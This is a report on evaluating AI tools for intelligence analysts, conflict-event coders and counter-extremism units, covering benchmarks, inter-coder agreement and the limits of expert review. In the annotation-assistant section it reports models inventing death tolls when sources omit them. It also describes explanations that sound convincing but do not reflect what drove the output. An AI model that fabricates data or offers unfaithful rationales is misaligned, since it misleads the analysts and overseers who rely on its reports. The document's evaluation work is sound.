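# Evaluating interpretable AI tools with intelligence, counter-extremism and conflict analysts

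## What analysts do and what they can be asked to judge

Intelligence analysts turn scattered and often unreliable information into judgements that others can act on. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, calls this work a delegation, because policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and an intelligence service does the sensing and sense-making for them. Police units, counter-extremism bodies and conflict researchers do related work on different material. All these groups increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, translate, link and summarise what they collect, and some use it to draft assessments.

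These organisations ask their own experts to judge the tools' output. The experts often also see an explanation of how the tool arrived at it. Evaluators want to know whether the explanation and the expert's review improve the final judgement or only make everyone more confident in it.

### Three kinds of analyst

An all-source analyst in an intelligence service combines reports from human agents, intercepted communications, satellite images and public material into a written assessment for a minister, an official or a commander. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports interviews with ten US military analysts who averaged ten years in the job. Their work did not typically include making decisions; they sifted, combined and reported information for a reader who decided. But interviewees also felt responsible for what the reader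 did next, to the point of "almost dictating" it.

A counter-extremism analyst may work in a police unit, a ministry, a charity or an online platform. The analyst reviews posts, videos, chat logs and pamphlets, sometimes with a referral from a teacher or a social worker, and decides whether a text calls for violence, whether a group belongs on a list, or whether a person needs attention. The analyst often produces a label or a short case note, and a mistake can affect a named individual.

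Conflict researchers work for universities, monitoring groups and aid organisations. They read news stories, local reports and bulletins from the field, and record each violent event as a row in a dataset, showing who attacked whom, where, on what day, and how many people died. They use a codebook to settle doubtful cases, because consistency over thousands of rows matters more than insight into any one event.

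Methods also vary within each group. *Collaborative sense making* (Baber, 2015) suggests that intelligence analysis probably has no single definitive method, since analysts choose from a broad range of approaches to suit the task. A tool that helps a tactical analyst track ships over the next 24 hours may be of no use to a colleague who has six months to assess a foreign leader's intentions.

### From a question to a written judgement

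*The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* (Pirolli and Card, 2005) presents a model of how analysts work, based on interviews and on analysts thinking aloud. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) ranks it among the most influential models in training and practice. The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems to matter. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges the extracts into a structure such as a timeline or a diagram of who answers to whom, forms hypotheses, and revises them until one fits the evidence well enough to write down. Analysts move constantly between the two loops, searching again when they form a new hypothesis.

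One of Pirolli's interviewees had six weeks to predict whether President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines would fall, whether there would be a coup, and how a coup would affect the country. The analyst knew nothing about the area, had no degree in political science, and started by reading travel books. About 80% of the information the analyst needed was in open sources.

Foraging for a question like that means going through far too much material. The analysts told Pirolli's team that perhaps 90% of what they received was useless, but that they still felt they had to read all of it. Pirolli and Card describe a trade-off among exploring (searching more widely), enriching (narrowing down the material) and exploiting (reading closely what is left). AI entered the work here first, because software can reduce the effort of scanning. An analyst with the Estrada question today could have a machine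 translate and rank the Manila newspapers overnight. The CIA's OSIRIS platform does this kind of work on open sources. It condenses large volumes of material into summaries and lets analysts put questions to a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

OSIRIS runs on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them summarise, translate, answer questions and write prose.

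The difficulties in the sensemaking loop are different. Pirolli's interviewees admitted that they tended to discount what they did not expect to see and to give more weight to the types of data they understood. Pirolli and Card therefore wanted technology to help analysts consider more hypotheses and to direct their attention to evidence that distinguishes between them. Until recently, few tools did this. Toniolo and colleagues observed in 2022 that automated tools helped analysts collect and display data and weigh hypotheses that someone had already listed, but that generating plausible hypotheses from the evidence was still mostly manual.

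A language model can now attempt that step and draft the judgement too, which changes what an evaluation has to cover. Testers can score a filter document by document, but that method doesn't work for a paragraph on the loyalty of the Philippine army, because the paragraph mixes facts, inferences and a degree of confidence, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

### What the CIA has put into use

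The clearest public account of current use is a speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, on 9 April 2026. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing it, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". None of the three outlets said what the report was about or how anyone had graded it.

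Ellis also announced AI "co-workers" and said, according to Semafor, that they would be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The co-workers are meant to help with triage, flag trends, draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the written rules by which agencies judge analysis. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. Ellis said the co-workers will not do the analysts' thinking for them. That is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgements, the part of an assessment that a busy reader is most likely to act on.

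The agency's tone has since become more urgent. In a speech on 30 June 2026, published as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke of widespread adoption of AI and promised to take "smart risks", experiment and correct course. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The goal is now to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe added that only people can decide which path to follow. Faster buying leaves less time for trials beforehand, so it becomes more important to notice errors once a tool is in use.

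### Oversight is not a test

Ellis and Ratcliffe were describing human oversight, in which a person reviews AI output in daily operation. Human-in-the-loop evaluation is a test in which people who would use a system judge its output, or researchers measure those people while they use it. Someone with an answer key can then count the mistakes a reviewer misses. Reviewers in daily operation work to a deadline without a key, and the mistakes they miss may never be discovered, so an agency can have people review every output without learning how often they catch errors.

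Analysts may not catch everything. People sometimes follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias. Analysts' own sense-making skills can also fade as AI takes over parts of the work. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends a plan to prevent this. It also recommends that analysts understand the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate where it will fail.

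Explanations are supposed to make the reviewer's job possible. An interpretable AI system is one whose output comes with a usable account of how the system reached it. Some systems are interpretable by design, such as a checklist that adds up points in plain view. Others need an added explanation, such as highlighted words, a list of the documents used, or a written rationale.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what drove the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can have either property without the other. A language model's rationale is generated text, and it can read like an experienced analyst's reasoning whether or not it matches the computation that produced the answer.

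### Four questions for an evaluation

Evaluators can check whether a tool's output is correct by comparing it with reference answers, which are based on known facts or expert agreement. For a tool that flags items, they usually report precision, the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly, and recall, the share of true cases that the tool flags. Once the reference answers exist, evaluators can make this comparison without observing analysts at work.

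Evaluators can ask whether an explanation is faithful to how the model produced its output. They test this by experimenting on the model, for example by removing the words that the explanation cites and seeing whether the output changes. Analysts cannot settle this question, because they can only report whether the explanation was plausible.

Evaluators can use questionnaires, interviews and usage logs to find out whether analysts will use the tool. They can also test whether analysts judge better with it by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't, on the same cases.

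Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists what its staff measure when analysts work with AI. They record performance (accuracy and speed), behaviour such as the words analysts use, physical signs such as heart rate, and subjective reports of trust, effort and frustration. These measures concern analysts' use of AI and their judgements. The list doesn't include a faithfulness check because that examines the model rather than the analyst.

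Researchers easily treat evidence that analysts would use a tool as evidence that it improves their analysis. Toniolo and colleagues built CISpaces, a tool that helps analysts lay out arguments for and against a hypothesis, and had intelligence analysts evaluate it. They concluded that its methods advance performance in intelligence analysis. However, they used the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether people find a system useful and easy to use and intend to adopt it. Their results are decent evidence on whether analysts would use CISpaces, but only indirect evidence on whether they would reason better with it.

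An older case shows why the distinction matters. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst uses a table to compare evidence with rival hypotheses and tries to disprove each one. Pirolli recounts an unpublished study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which analysts worked cases with and without a software version of the method. They found the software easy to learn, were confident that it would make their analysis more thorough, and were inclined to use it again. Pirolli's own group later tested the software in a classroom at the Naval Postgraduate School, and its users considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses than people who followed the method by hand. The first study compared the software with nothing and the second compared it with paper, so the second result does not refute the first, but the analysts' confidence would not have predicted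 it.

All four answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a counter-extremism unit tests a tool on 1,000 posts, 100 of which call for violence according to a panel of specialists. The tool flags 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, so its precision and recall are both 90%. It highlights a threatening phrase in each flagged post. Nearly all the flags remain when the testers delete the highlighted phrases, but most disappear when they delete a footer that one violent channel attaches to everything it publishes.

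The unit's analysts like the tool and use it every day of the trial. They find 93 of the 100 posts without it and raise about as many false alarms as the tool does. They find only 90 when they use it, because they stop opening the posts it has not flagged, but they finish in a third of the time.

So the tool's output is mostly right but its explanation is false, and the analysts want the tool even though their judgement is slightly worse with it. The unit should decide whether the time saved is worth three missed posts, and one with a large backlog might reasonably decide that it is. The footer is a greater concern, because if the channel drops it, the 90% figure will no longer hold, and the analysts will have had no warning from the highlighted phrases.

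Much of the testing inside agencies is secret, and published experiments often use cadets, students or members of the public, whose results may not carry over to analysts. In a study at the research organisation MITRE, cited by Pirolli, people who used the competing-hypotheses method distorted the evidence less than people who did not, but the benefit was larger for non-experts than for experts. A trial on students could therefore overstate how much a tool helps analysts. Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) point out that research on analysts' sensemaking typically looks at individuals or small groups, whereas many people handle an agency's assessment.

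### Why the right answer is late, secret or disputed

Two of the four questions, whether the output is right and whether analysts judge better, depend on knowing the truth. Dstl distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as where a column of tanks is, has a definite answer that more information will supply. A mystery, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, has no answer to find yet. Pirolli reproduces a finer scale from the US Joint Military Intelligence College. On this scale, as tasks move from looking something up to predicting the future, they depend less on facts and more on judgement, and the probability of error rises. The tasks that are easiest to score are therefore the ones where analysts need the least help with judgement.

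Analysts sometimes learn only much later whether a judgement was right, and sometimes they never do. If police act on a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been right and the police may have prevented the attack, or there may have been no plot. Dstl's staff concede that they rarely know what would have happened if people had acted differently. They add that the military has few people free for controlled trials, so even when they gather data, there may be too little for statistical significance.

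Other answers exist but are hidden, because adversaries deceive, armies conceal their losses, and an agency that learns the truth may classify it. Some research on analysts is secret too, and according to Pirolli's report, many studies of how they work will probably never reach the public literature.

Some answers remain disputed even after all the facts are in. Estrada left the presidential palace in January 2001, after mass protests and after the armed forces had withdrawn their support. The Philippine Supreme Court held that he had resigned, but his supporters called it a coup. Anyone grading that six-week assessment could have established that he fell, but whether there was a coup would still have been in dispute.

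Extremism is harder still to judge because the category itself is political. In October 2021 the CIA published an analysis of women's role in violent white extremist radicalisation and recruitment. Under Ratcliffe, the agency later retracted it along with other analyses, saying they fell short of its standards of impartiality. An evaluator who had used that analysis as a model answer would have had to decide whether to keep it, and new facts about extremists would not have settled the question.

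When evaluators can't establish the truth, they usually put the case to several experts and treat the shared answer as the reference answer. This is a useful test of whether a tool matches current professional opinion, but that opinion can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most Western intelligence agencies believed the country had weapons of mass destruction, so a panel of experts in 2002 would probably have marked a confident claim that it did as correct. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The British inquiry into the war, which Toniolo and colleagues quote, asked whether the government's statements had conveyed more certainty than the intelligence justified.

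## Building reference answers for conflict data

Conflict researchers face a milder version of the problem posed by Iraq's missing weapons, because most of what they record has already happened and somebody usually reported it. They still have to decide what each report describes, and two careful readers can disagree. Evaluators score AI tools against those decisions, so the scores are only as reliable as the procedure used to produce the reference answers.

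### From a news report to a row of data

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) began in 2010 as a small academic project on Africa and is now a non-profit that covers the whole world. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that about 200 researchers who know their region and its languages go through set lists of sources every week. They enter each event as a row with a short note in English. According to ACLED's account of its methods, the coder first decides whether a report describes violence, a demonstration or a non-violent "strategic development" such as a wave of arrests, then picks one of six event types and one of 25 sub-types.

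The project has rules for many questions that a reader might otherwise answer by instinct. If nobody knows who carried out an attack, the coder enters an "Unidentified Armed Group" and changes the entry if a group later claims responsibility. If sources give different death tolls, the coder uses the most conservative one. Coders do not record who started a clash, because accounts of blame depend heavily on the source. An AI tool that read the same articles and named the most likely attacker might therefore be marked wrong even if it was correct.

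Three rounds of review follow the initial coding. ACLED (2023) describes researchers checking their own work for consistency, a research manager comparing it with other work from the region, and a final reviewer comparing regions. Semnani and colleagues, whose team included ACLED staff, instead say that a second researcher who knows the region does the first check. The later reviewers rely mainly on the English notes, so if the first reviewer is also the coder, a misreading of a Burmese article could pass all three rounds without a second Burmese reader seeing the original.

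ACLED's quality team also checked 1,265 randomly selected events against the codebook. They found 5 events with the wrong type, 32 with a missing participant, 12 with an inaccurate location and 30 with other problems. Fewer than 1% of all the labels were wrong, but each event has many labels, so up to 79 events, or about 6%, had at least one error. An evaluator should look at the error rate for the field the tool will fill in, which was 0.4% for event type but 2.5% for missing participants. The auditors worked for ACLED and compared its entries with its own rules, so the audit is good evidence of careful coding, but it could not find events that no source had reported.

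### Building a reference set

An organisation that wants to test a tool on its own material can follow much the same procedure on a smaller scale. It draws a sample of cases, has at least two people code them independently, measures how closely they agree, and asks a third person to settle any disagreements.

A random sample shows how the tool would do on ordinary traffic, but it may contain very few of the cases that matter most. Semnani and colleagues built a public test set from ACLED records in 20 languages and reduced the share of the most common event types in each. Even so, a program that labelled every Korean report a peaceful protest would have been right 98.8% of the time, while their best trained model reached 99.6%. The same approach would score 19% in Burmese. The model's Korean score is therefore almost no evidence of skill. Reducing the common types also changes the base rate,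 and with rare events that can make a tool's flags look far more trustworthy than they are.

The answer must also be recoverable from what the tool receives. ACLED's coders consult maps, images and several articles, so a record may include a village that one article never mentions. A model given only that article would lose points for leaving the village out. Semnani and colleagues removed from each location whatever the paired article did not support, and their spot checks found 97% of the revised locations correct.

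In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), two people experienced with humanitarian interviews each read the same 150 transcripts and chose the speaker's main unmet need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety or discrimination. They disagreed on 8 transcripts (5.3%), and a lead researcher read both coders' reasons and made the final decision. The coders also rated how relevant every other category was, so the team could later tell whether a model had picked a real but secondary need or one the speaker never mentioned.

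The reference set should keep both original labels alongside the adjudicator's final one, because some disagreements are slips but others arise where the text doesn't settle the matter. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, call the line between a battle and violence against civilians the most contested decision in ACLED's data. The coder has to judge whether the armed men belonged to an organised group and whether the attackers meant to hit civilians, and the notes often leave both unclear. In one Cameroonian case, labelled violence against civilians, soldiers injured a woman when they fired at a building they believed held separatists. In another, police killed one suspected Boko Haram fighter and arrested a second. The label is battle, though it depends heavily on whether the suspicion was right.

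If the evaluators keep both coders' labels, they can report a tool's score separately for clear and contested cases. Muki and Owolabi had no such labels and estimated ambiguity mostly from the AI models' disagreement and uncertainty. That is a reasonable substitute, but an event that every model gets wrong with high confidence will count as clear.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Coders agree on many cases simply because most reports don't describe the event they are looking for. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and each marks 10 as attacks on civilians, but only 5 reports are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 reports, but 85 of those are reports that neither coder marked.

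| | Second coder: attack | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: attack | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders gave the same answer on 90 of the 100 reports, so their raw agreement is 90%. But if each had marked 10 reports at random, they would both have marked a given report 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both left it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% of reports by chance.

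Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders actually filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' kappa here is below 0.5, which fits the fact that each confirmed only half of the other's attacks. If each had marked 50 reports as attacks and they had agreed on 45 of those, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

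Kappa has a known weakness with lopsided categories, where it can be low even though the coders rarely differ. Marston and colleagues mention an alternative for such data, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 reports above, AC1 is 0.88. Both numbers are correct, but an evaluator who publishes only one decides for readers which measure to use, so it is safer to print the whole table.

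Marston and colleagues measured agreement between their two coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for missing answers. The coders' alpha was 0.938. By the usual convention, 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative.

None of these coefficients shows that the coders are right. They measure reliability (consistency) rather than validity (accuracy), a standard distinction set out in Öberg (2025). Öberg was defending the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, an older conflict dataset, against a comparison that favoured ACLED and that Öberg considers misleading. The two projects define political violence differently, so their data on a country such as Mexico differ widely. Each can be consistent by its own rules, but a model that reproduced one dataset perfectly would do badly against the other.

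### Six models on Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi tested whether language models can assign ACLED's six event types. They took 1,000 events from each of Nigeria and Cameroon between 2020 and 2024, half involving state forces. Four models were small, general-purpose models that anyone can download. The researchers had further trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The last two columns of the table show how often each model confused battles with attacks on civilians in Cameroon, out of 339 battles and 362 attacks.

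| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

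The direction of the errors is the most useful result. Gemma misclassified 62 Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. A monitoring group that relied on it would accuse armed forces of crimes in fights between combatants, and could not detect this bias from the overall accuracy figure. The further training almost removed the imbalance.

Muki and Owolabi also report that in Nigeria the trained models label events involving state forces as violence against civilians about 31 percentage points less often than events involving other groups. They treat this gap as bias, but the measure doesn't take the correct labels into account. AfroConfliBERT disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, 28 errors can change the gap by at most 6 points, so at least 25 points must already be in ACLED's labels. State forces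 may attack civilians in a smaller share of their recorded events, or sources and coders may treat them more leniently, and a test scored against ACLED cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A better comparison uses only events that ACLED recorded as attacks on civilians. Among those events in Nigeria, Mistral recognised attacks by the state 22.5 percentage points less often than attacks by other groups, and AfroConfliLLAMA 6.6 points less often. These gaps are evidence of a fault in the models.

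The study's advice on human review also needs care. Muki and Owolabi estimate that people would have to check about 47% of Cameroonian cases to keep accuracy above 80%. This matches Mistral's results, but the models with further training were over 94% accurate without any review. The estimate assumes that people check the cases where the model's reported confidence is low. About 19% of Mistral's unreviewed labels would still be wrong.

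Two features of the design limit what the high scores mean. First, the models read ACLED's notes rather than news articles, and the person who wrote each note had already decided what kind of event it was. Second, "strategic developments" is a poor target category, one of six in the test. ACLED says that it does not code these events systematically, because an arrest that matters in one country may be routine in another. In Cameroon the models often labelled these events as violence against civilians, and some of that confusion may come from how the category is coded.

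### Ideal experts or ordinary practice

Over three days in April 2026, Marston and colleagues tested 46 configurations of models from six companies on their 150 transcripts. Each model received the same codebook as the human coders and coded every transcript seven times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached an alpha of 0.80 against the expert standard. The top models' answers matched the standard on 87 to 93% of transcripts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 92.6%. Settings made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.84 when it reasoned step by step first.

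Most of the better models' errors were mild, in that they picked a need the speaker had stressed but not the main one. The serious errors were concentrated in particular categories. Physical safety was disproportionately hard for 13 of the 14 models studied closely. Several models coded discrimination as a need for whatever service the speaker had been refused, and some transcripts that merely mentioned children were coded as education. These category-level results rest on few cases. Only 19 transcripts tested discrimination, so a single answer moves a model's score in that category by about five points.

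The researchers argue that their benchmark may understate the models' value, because their coders had experience, a good codebook and time to think. In many aid organisations, programme staff code interviews in a hurry, with no training in the codebook and nobody to settle disagreements. The researchers suggest that 87 to 93% may be more consistent than what such organisations get now.

Ordinary practice is the right comparison for a decision about deployment. An organisation gains nothing by rejecting a tool that falls short of two experts and an adjudicator if it then goes back to an untrained colleague with a spreadsheet. But no programme staff coded the study's 150 transcripts under their usual conditions, so the claim that models may do better than ordinary practice is a plausible guess. KoboToolbox, the data-collection platform that ran the study, has built AI coding into its product,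 which is a reason to want that comparison measured.

Ordinary practice also differs a lot between organisations. ACLED's routine work, with its three reviews and an audited error rate below 1%, is close to the ideal, so the argument is weak there. It is much stronger for a field office with a thousand unread interviews.

An average can mislead even where ordinary practice is poor. Suppose 100 of those thousand interviews are mainly about physical safety. Staff who get 80% right in every category will find 80 of them. A model that is right 90% of the time overall, but makes half its mistakes on safety, will find only 50. Despite its higher average, the model misses 30 more people who said they were in danger. Staff errors may also vary from person to person, so a colleague might notice them, whereas the best models gave the same answer in all seven runs, even when it was wrong.

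Evaluators still need the experts' adjudicated answers as the standard. They can have ordinary staff and the model code the same cases, score both against those answers, and compare the results category by category. The staff's scores then serve as a baseline for the tool's.

### When coders see the model's suggestions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, came closer to measuring real practice. They worked with experts on the Global Terrorism Database, whose coders first group documents that describe the same incident and then fill in its details. The experts sorted 500 documents from February 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, into 371 groups, one for each incident. The best automated method, which used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reproduced 203 of these groups exactly.

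The experts then coded nine details, such as country, target and number killed, for 212 incidents, with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions cut coding time by 25%. The experts adopted them about 60% of the time, ranging from 92% for the country to 40% for the location, which the instructions defined loosely. Experts who had not seen the suggestions gave the same answers as the model more than 55% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement among the experts was therefore also low, although some of the mismatches will be differences of wording.

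The models did worst when a source omitted a detail. Most of them correctly reported it as unavailable only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they made up a value, such as a death toll, that would look the same as a real one in a database.

Agreement among the coders rose when they could see the suggestions. Better information could explain the rise, but so could several coders accepting the same suggestion, and the agreement figure alone cannot separate the two. People who build a reference set should therefore never see the model's output while they code, because evaluators would then be scoring the model against answers it had influenced. ACLED's users may one day have to ask whether its coders saw such output. In *Assessing Challenges*, Hart (2025), speaking as the project's head of data collection, described targeted scraping of sources, automated tagging and review processes adjusted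 for faster publication. These tools help to gather and label material, but ACLED's researchers still code the events.

### Source bias and prior exposure

A tool and its reference answers can miss the same events. ACLED compared how different types of source covered the war in Syria and found that traditional media concentrated on Damascus and a few other areas and missed the vast majority of the information on the war against Islamic State. Local partners supplied most of ACLED's information. If evaluators drew both the test articles and the reference answers from traditional media, a tool could score 100% while missing much of that war.

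Preparing data for a test can make this worse. Semnani and colleagues left out all social media posts, because many depended on images, and the shortest 1% of documents, which often came from local partners. Both decisions were sensible, but together they weight the test towards conventional news, so a good score is weak evidence of performance on the sources that ACLED worked hard to add.

Sources also differ in how they describe the same act. When Muki and Owolabi added "unprovoked" to Nigerian event notes, the label changed in 21% of 114 trials, compared with 4% for neutral edits such as changing the day of the week. Their most striking result, that adding "violating human rights" to notes from Cameroon changed the label 67% of the time, comes from only six trials. Warring parties choose loaded words deliberately, so a model that does well on ACLED's notes may do worse on a militia's press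 release.

Prior exposure also inflates scores, because a model can do well on cases that resemble its training material even if it can't handle new ones. Semnani and colleagues trained models on events from January to March 2024 and tested them on events from April 2024 onwards. They measured how well the models identified participants using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. The best of these models scored 82.7 overall, but it scored 84.5 on groups that had appeared in its training data and only 12.6 on new ones. New militias form all the time in conflicts, and analysts probably need the most help with those.

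Splitting the data by date controls what the researchers trained the model on, but not what was in its earlier training data. ACLED's records and the news reports behind them are online, and a commercial model may have been trained on both. Exposure can also be indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the invented transcripts for the humanitarian benchmark, and was then tested on them alongside other models and had the fourth-highest overall score. Marston and colleagues found no sign that writing the transcripts had improved its score, but they could not rule it out.

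### Forecasts and recent events

Testing on events from after the model's training ended is a remedy with a drawback, because the newest records are the most likely to be revised. About 10% of the events that ACLED's researchers submitted each week in 2020 were updates to existing entries, and *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) finds that forecasts that treat the latest counts as complete are likely to be biased and to understate uncertainty.

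The same delay can distort a forecast's score. If a model predicts 40 attacks in a province next month and the first count is 31, it seems to have overestimated badly. If late reports raise the count to 41, the forecast was nearly right. Evaluators can avoid both problems by storing the model's answers before the events happen, or before anyone has coded them, then waiting several months to score those answers against a dated copy of the data.

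Evaluators can at least check forecast event counts against the actual counts once those are available. The West Africa, humanitarian and terrorism-database studies all scored categories or short entries, and none asked experts to grade a forecast or a written analysis of a conflict. Graders can't check an explanation of why a ceasefire is failing against a row in ACLED, so they need a standard for the reasoning as well as the facts.

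## Testing tools that flag extremism and radicalisation

Counter-extremism analysts have no codebook that they all accept, unlike ACLED's coders, who can look up what counts as a battle. The material these analysts look for is also often so rare that even an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms.

### Posts, groups and people

On Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, "going ER" means committing mass murder. ER stands for Elliot Rodger, a killer whom the forum treats as an icon. If a member writes that he was glad to hear somebody had gone ER, analysts might want to know whether the text praises violence, whether the phrase is spreading to other forums, or whether its author is likely to attack anyone. Answering one of these questions correctly doesn't answer the others.

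Evaluators can score a tool that classifies content against experts' labels, but the score tells them nothing about the authors.

Testing a tool that tracks extremist groups requires dated material. Evaluators can replay a year of posts in order, record how long the tool takes to detect a new slogan or a move to another platform, and compare that with when analysts noticed. Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways to Radicalisation*, argue that classifying single posts misses how members influence one another and how their views shift over time. They suggest predicting how long a user will stay in an extremist community, or whether the user will join another one. These predictions are practical to test because researchers can observe both outcomes, but a user can stay in an extremist community for years without harming anyone.

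A tool that assesses a person has to predict their future behaviour correctly. To test it, evaluators would need to record its assessments and follow the people assessed for years, and an intervention during that time could change the outcome.

### Three definitions and one expert

Radicalisation has no agreed definition, which Talat and colleagues trace to the disciplines that study it. Psychologists look at individual vulnerability, political scientists at violence and the state's response, and computer scientists often leave their definition implicit in what they measure. Terrorism may be easier to define. According to Perspectives on Terrorism's *Volume XX, Issue 2, 2026* (2026), Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić analysed 470 definitions and found a stable core. But terrorism is a kind of act, while extremism also includes beliefs that may never lead to one.

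Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, tested how much the choice of definition matters. They took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of English text for training language models, and asked four models to find extremist speech under three definitions:

- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy others' rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create conditions in which others can do so.
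- The researcher J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't survive or succeed without hostile action against another group. Hostile action can be as mild as a verbal attack.
- Alex Schmid, a terrorism scholar, describes political expression outside the moderate mainstream and lists typical traits, such as intolerance and a willingness to use any means.

A plan to replace parliament with a dictator fits the British definition even if it names no enemy group. Berger's definition can cover a rant that proposes no change in government but in which the author claims that their own group can survive only by abusing a minority.

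Gemma 4, one of the four models, flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the British one. The British and Berger sets shared 153 documents. The researchers also gave each model all three definitions at once and asked whether a text met any of them. This combined prompt should never produce fewer flags than a single definition, but Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262 documents with it and 1,356 with Berger's definition alone. Evaluators can run the same check without expert labels on any tool that accepts a written definition.

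Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of Gemma's flagged texts, ten per definition, all of which a second model had confirmed. Mattheis judged only ten to be extremist: five from the British set, three from Schmid's and two from Berger's. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative, four were news articles, and four were partisan or violent but not extremist. Another four were political discussions from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not classify without local knowledge. One text was harmless, and one presented extreme ideas as normal.

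Mattheis looked for known extremist narratives, promotion of extremist figures, and extremist conspiracy theories. This standard differed from any Gemma had received, so the 20% result does not measure how often the model applied Berger's definition correctly. Four of the Berger texts were hate speech, and some of those may well meet Berger's definition. With ten texts per definition, the gap between five and two could also be due to chance.

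An expert's label therefore depends on the definition as well as the text. Evaluators should give the experts and the tool the same written definition. Mattheis worked alone, so nobody knows how often another specialist would have disagreed.

### Words that outsiders misread

Extremist groups develop vocabularies that outsiders don't understand. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, collected 19.4 million posts from Incels and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. When they gave Llama 3.3 a post about "normies roping", meaning ordinary people killing themselves, the model translated it as average people forming romantic relationships.

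For a larger test, the researchers used software to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral scholars who specialise in these groups' online rhetoric saw each word with ten example posts and decided whether its use in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the speaker belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels but only 399 from Stormfront. The best model reached an F1 of 80.0 on the Incels words and 64.4 on the Stormfront ones. The Incels score was partly due to recurring word parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and it fell to 71.0 when words containing them were excluded.

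The models explained terms more accurately when they had more context. Llama 3.3 explained 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten example posts. The best result for Stormfront was about 73.5%, perhaps because its members use more acronyms and symbols, which a reader can't work out from the surrounding sentence. Evaluators may therefore underrate a tool if they test it on isolated words, or overrate it if they supply ten well-chosen posts when analysts will have only one.

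Recognising a word is not enough to identify a threat. One post in the collection advises readers to "gymcel", which means to exercise, and a tool that treated such vocabulary as a warning sign would flag this fitness advice.

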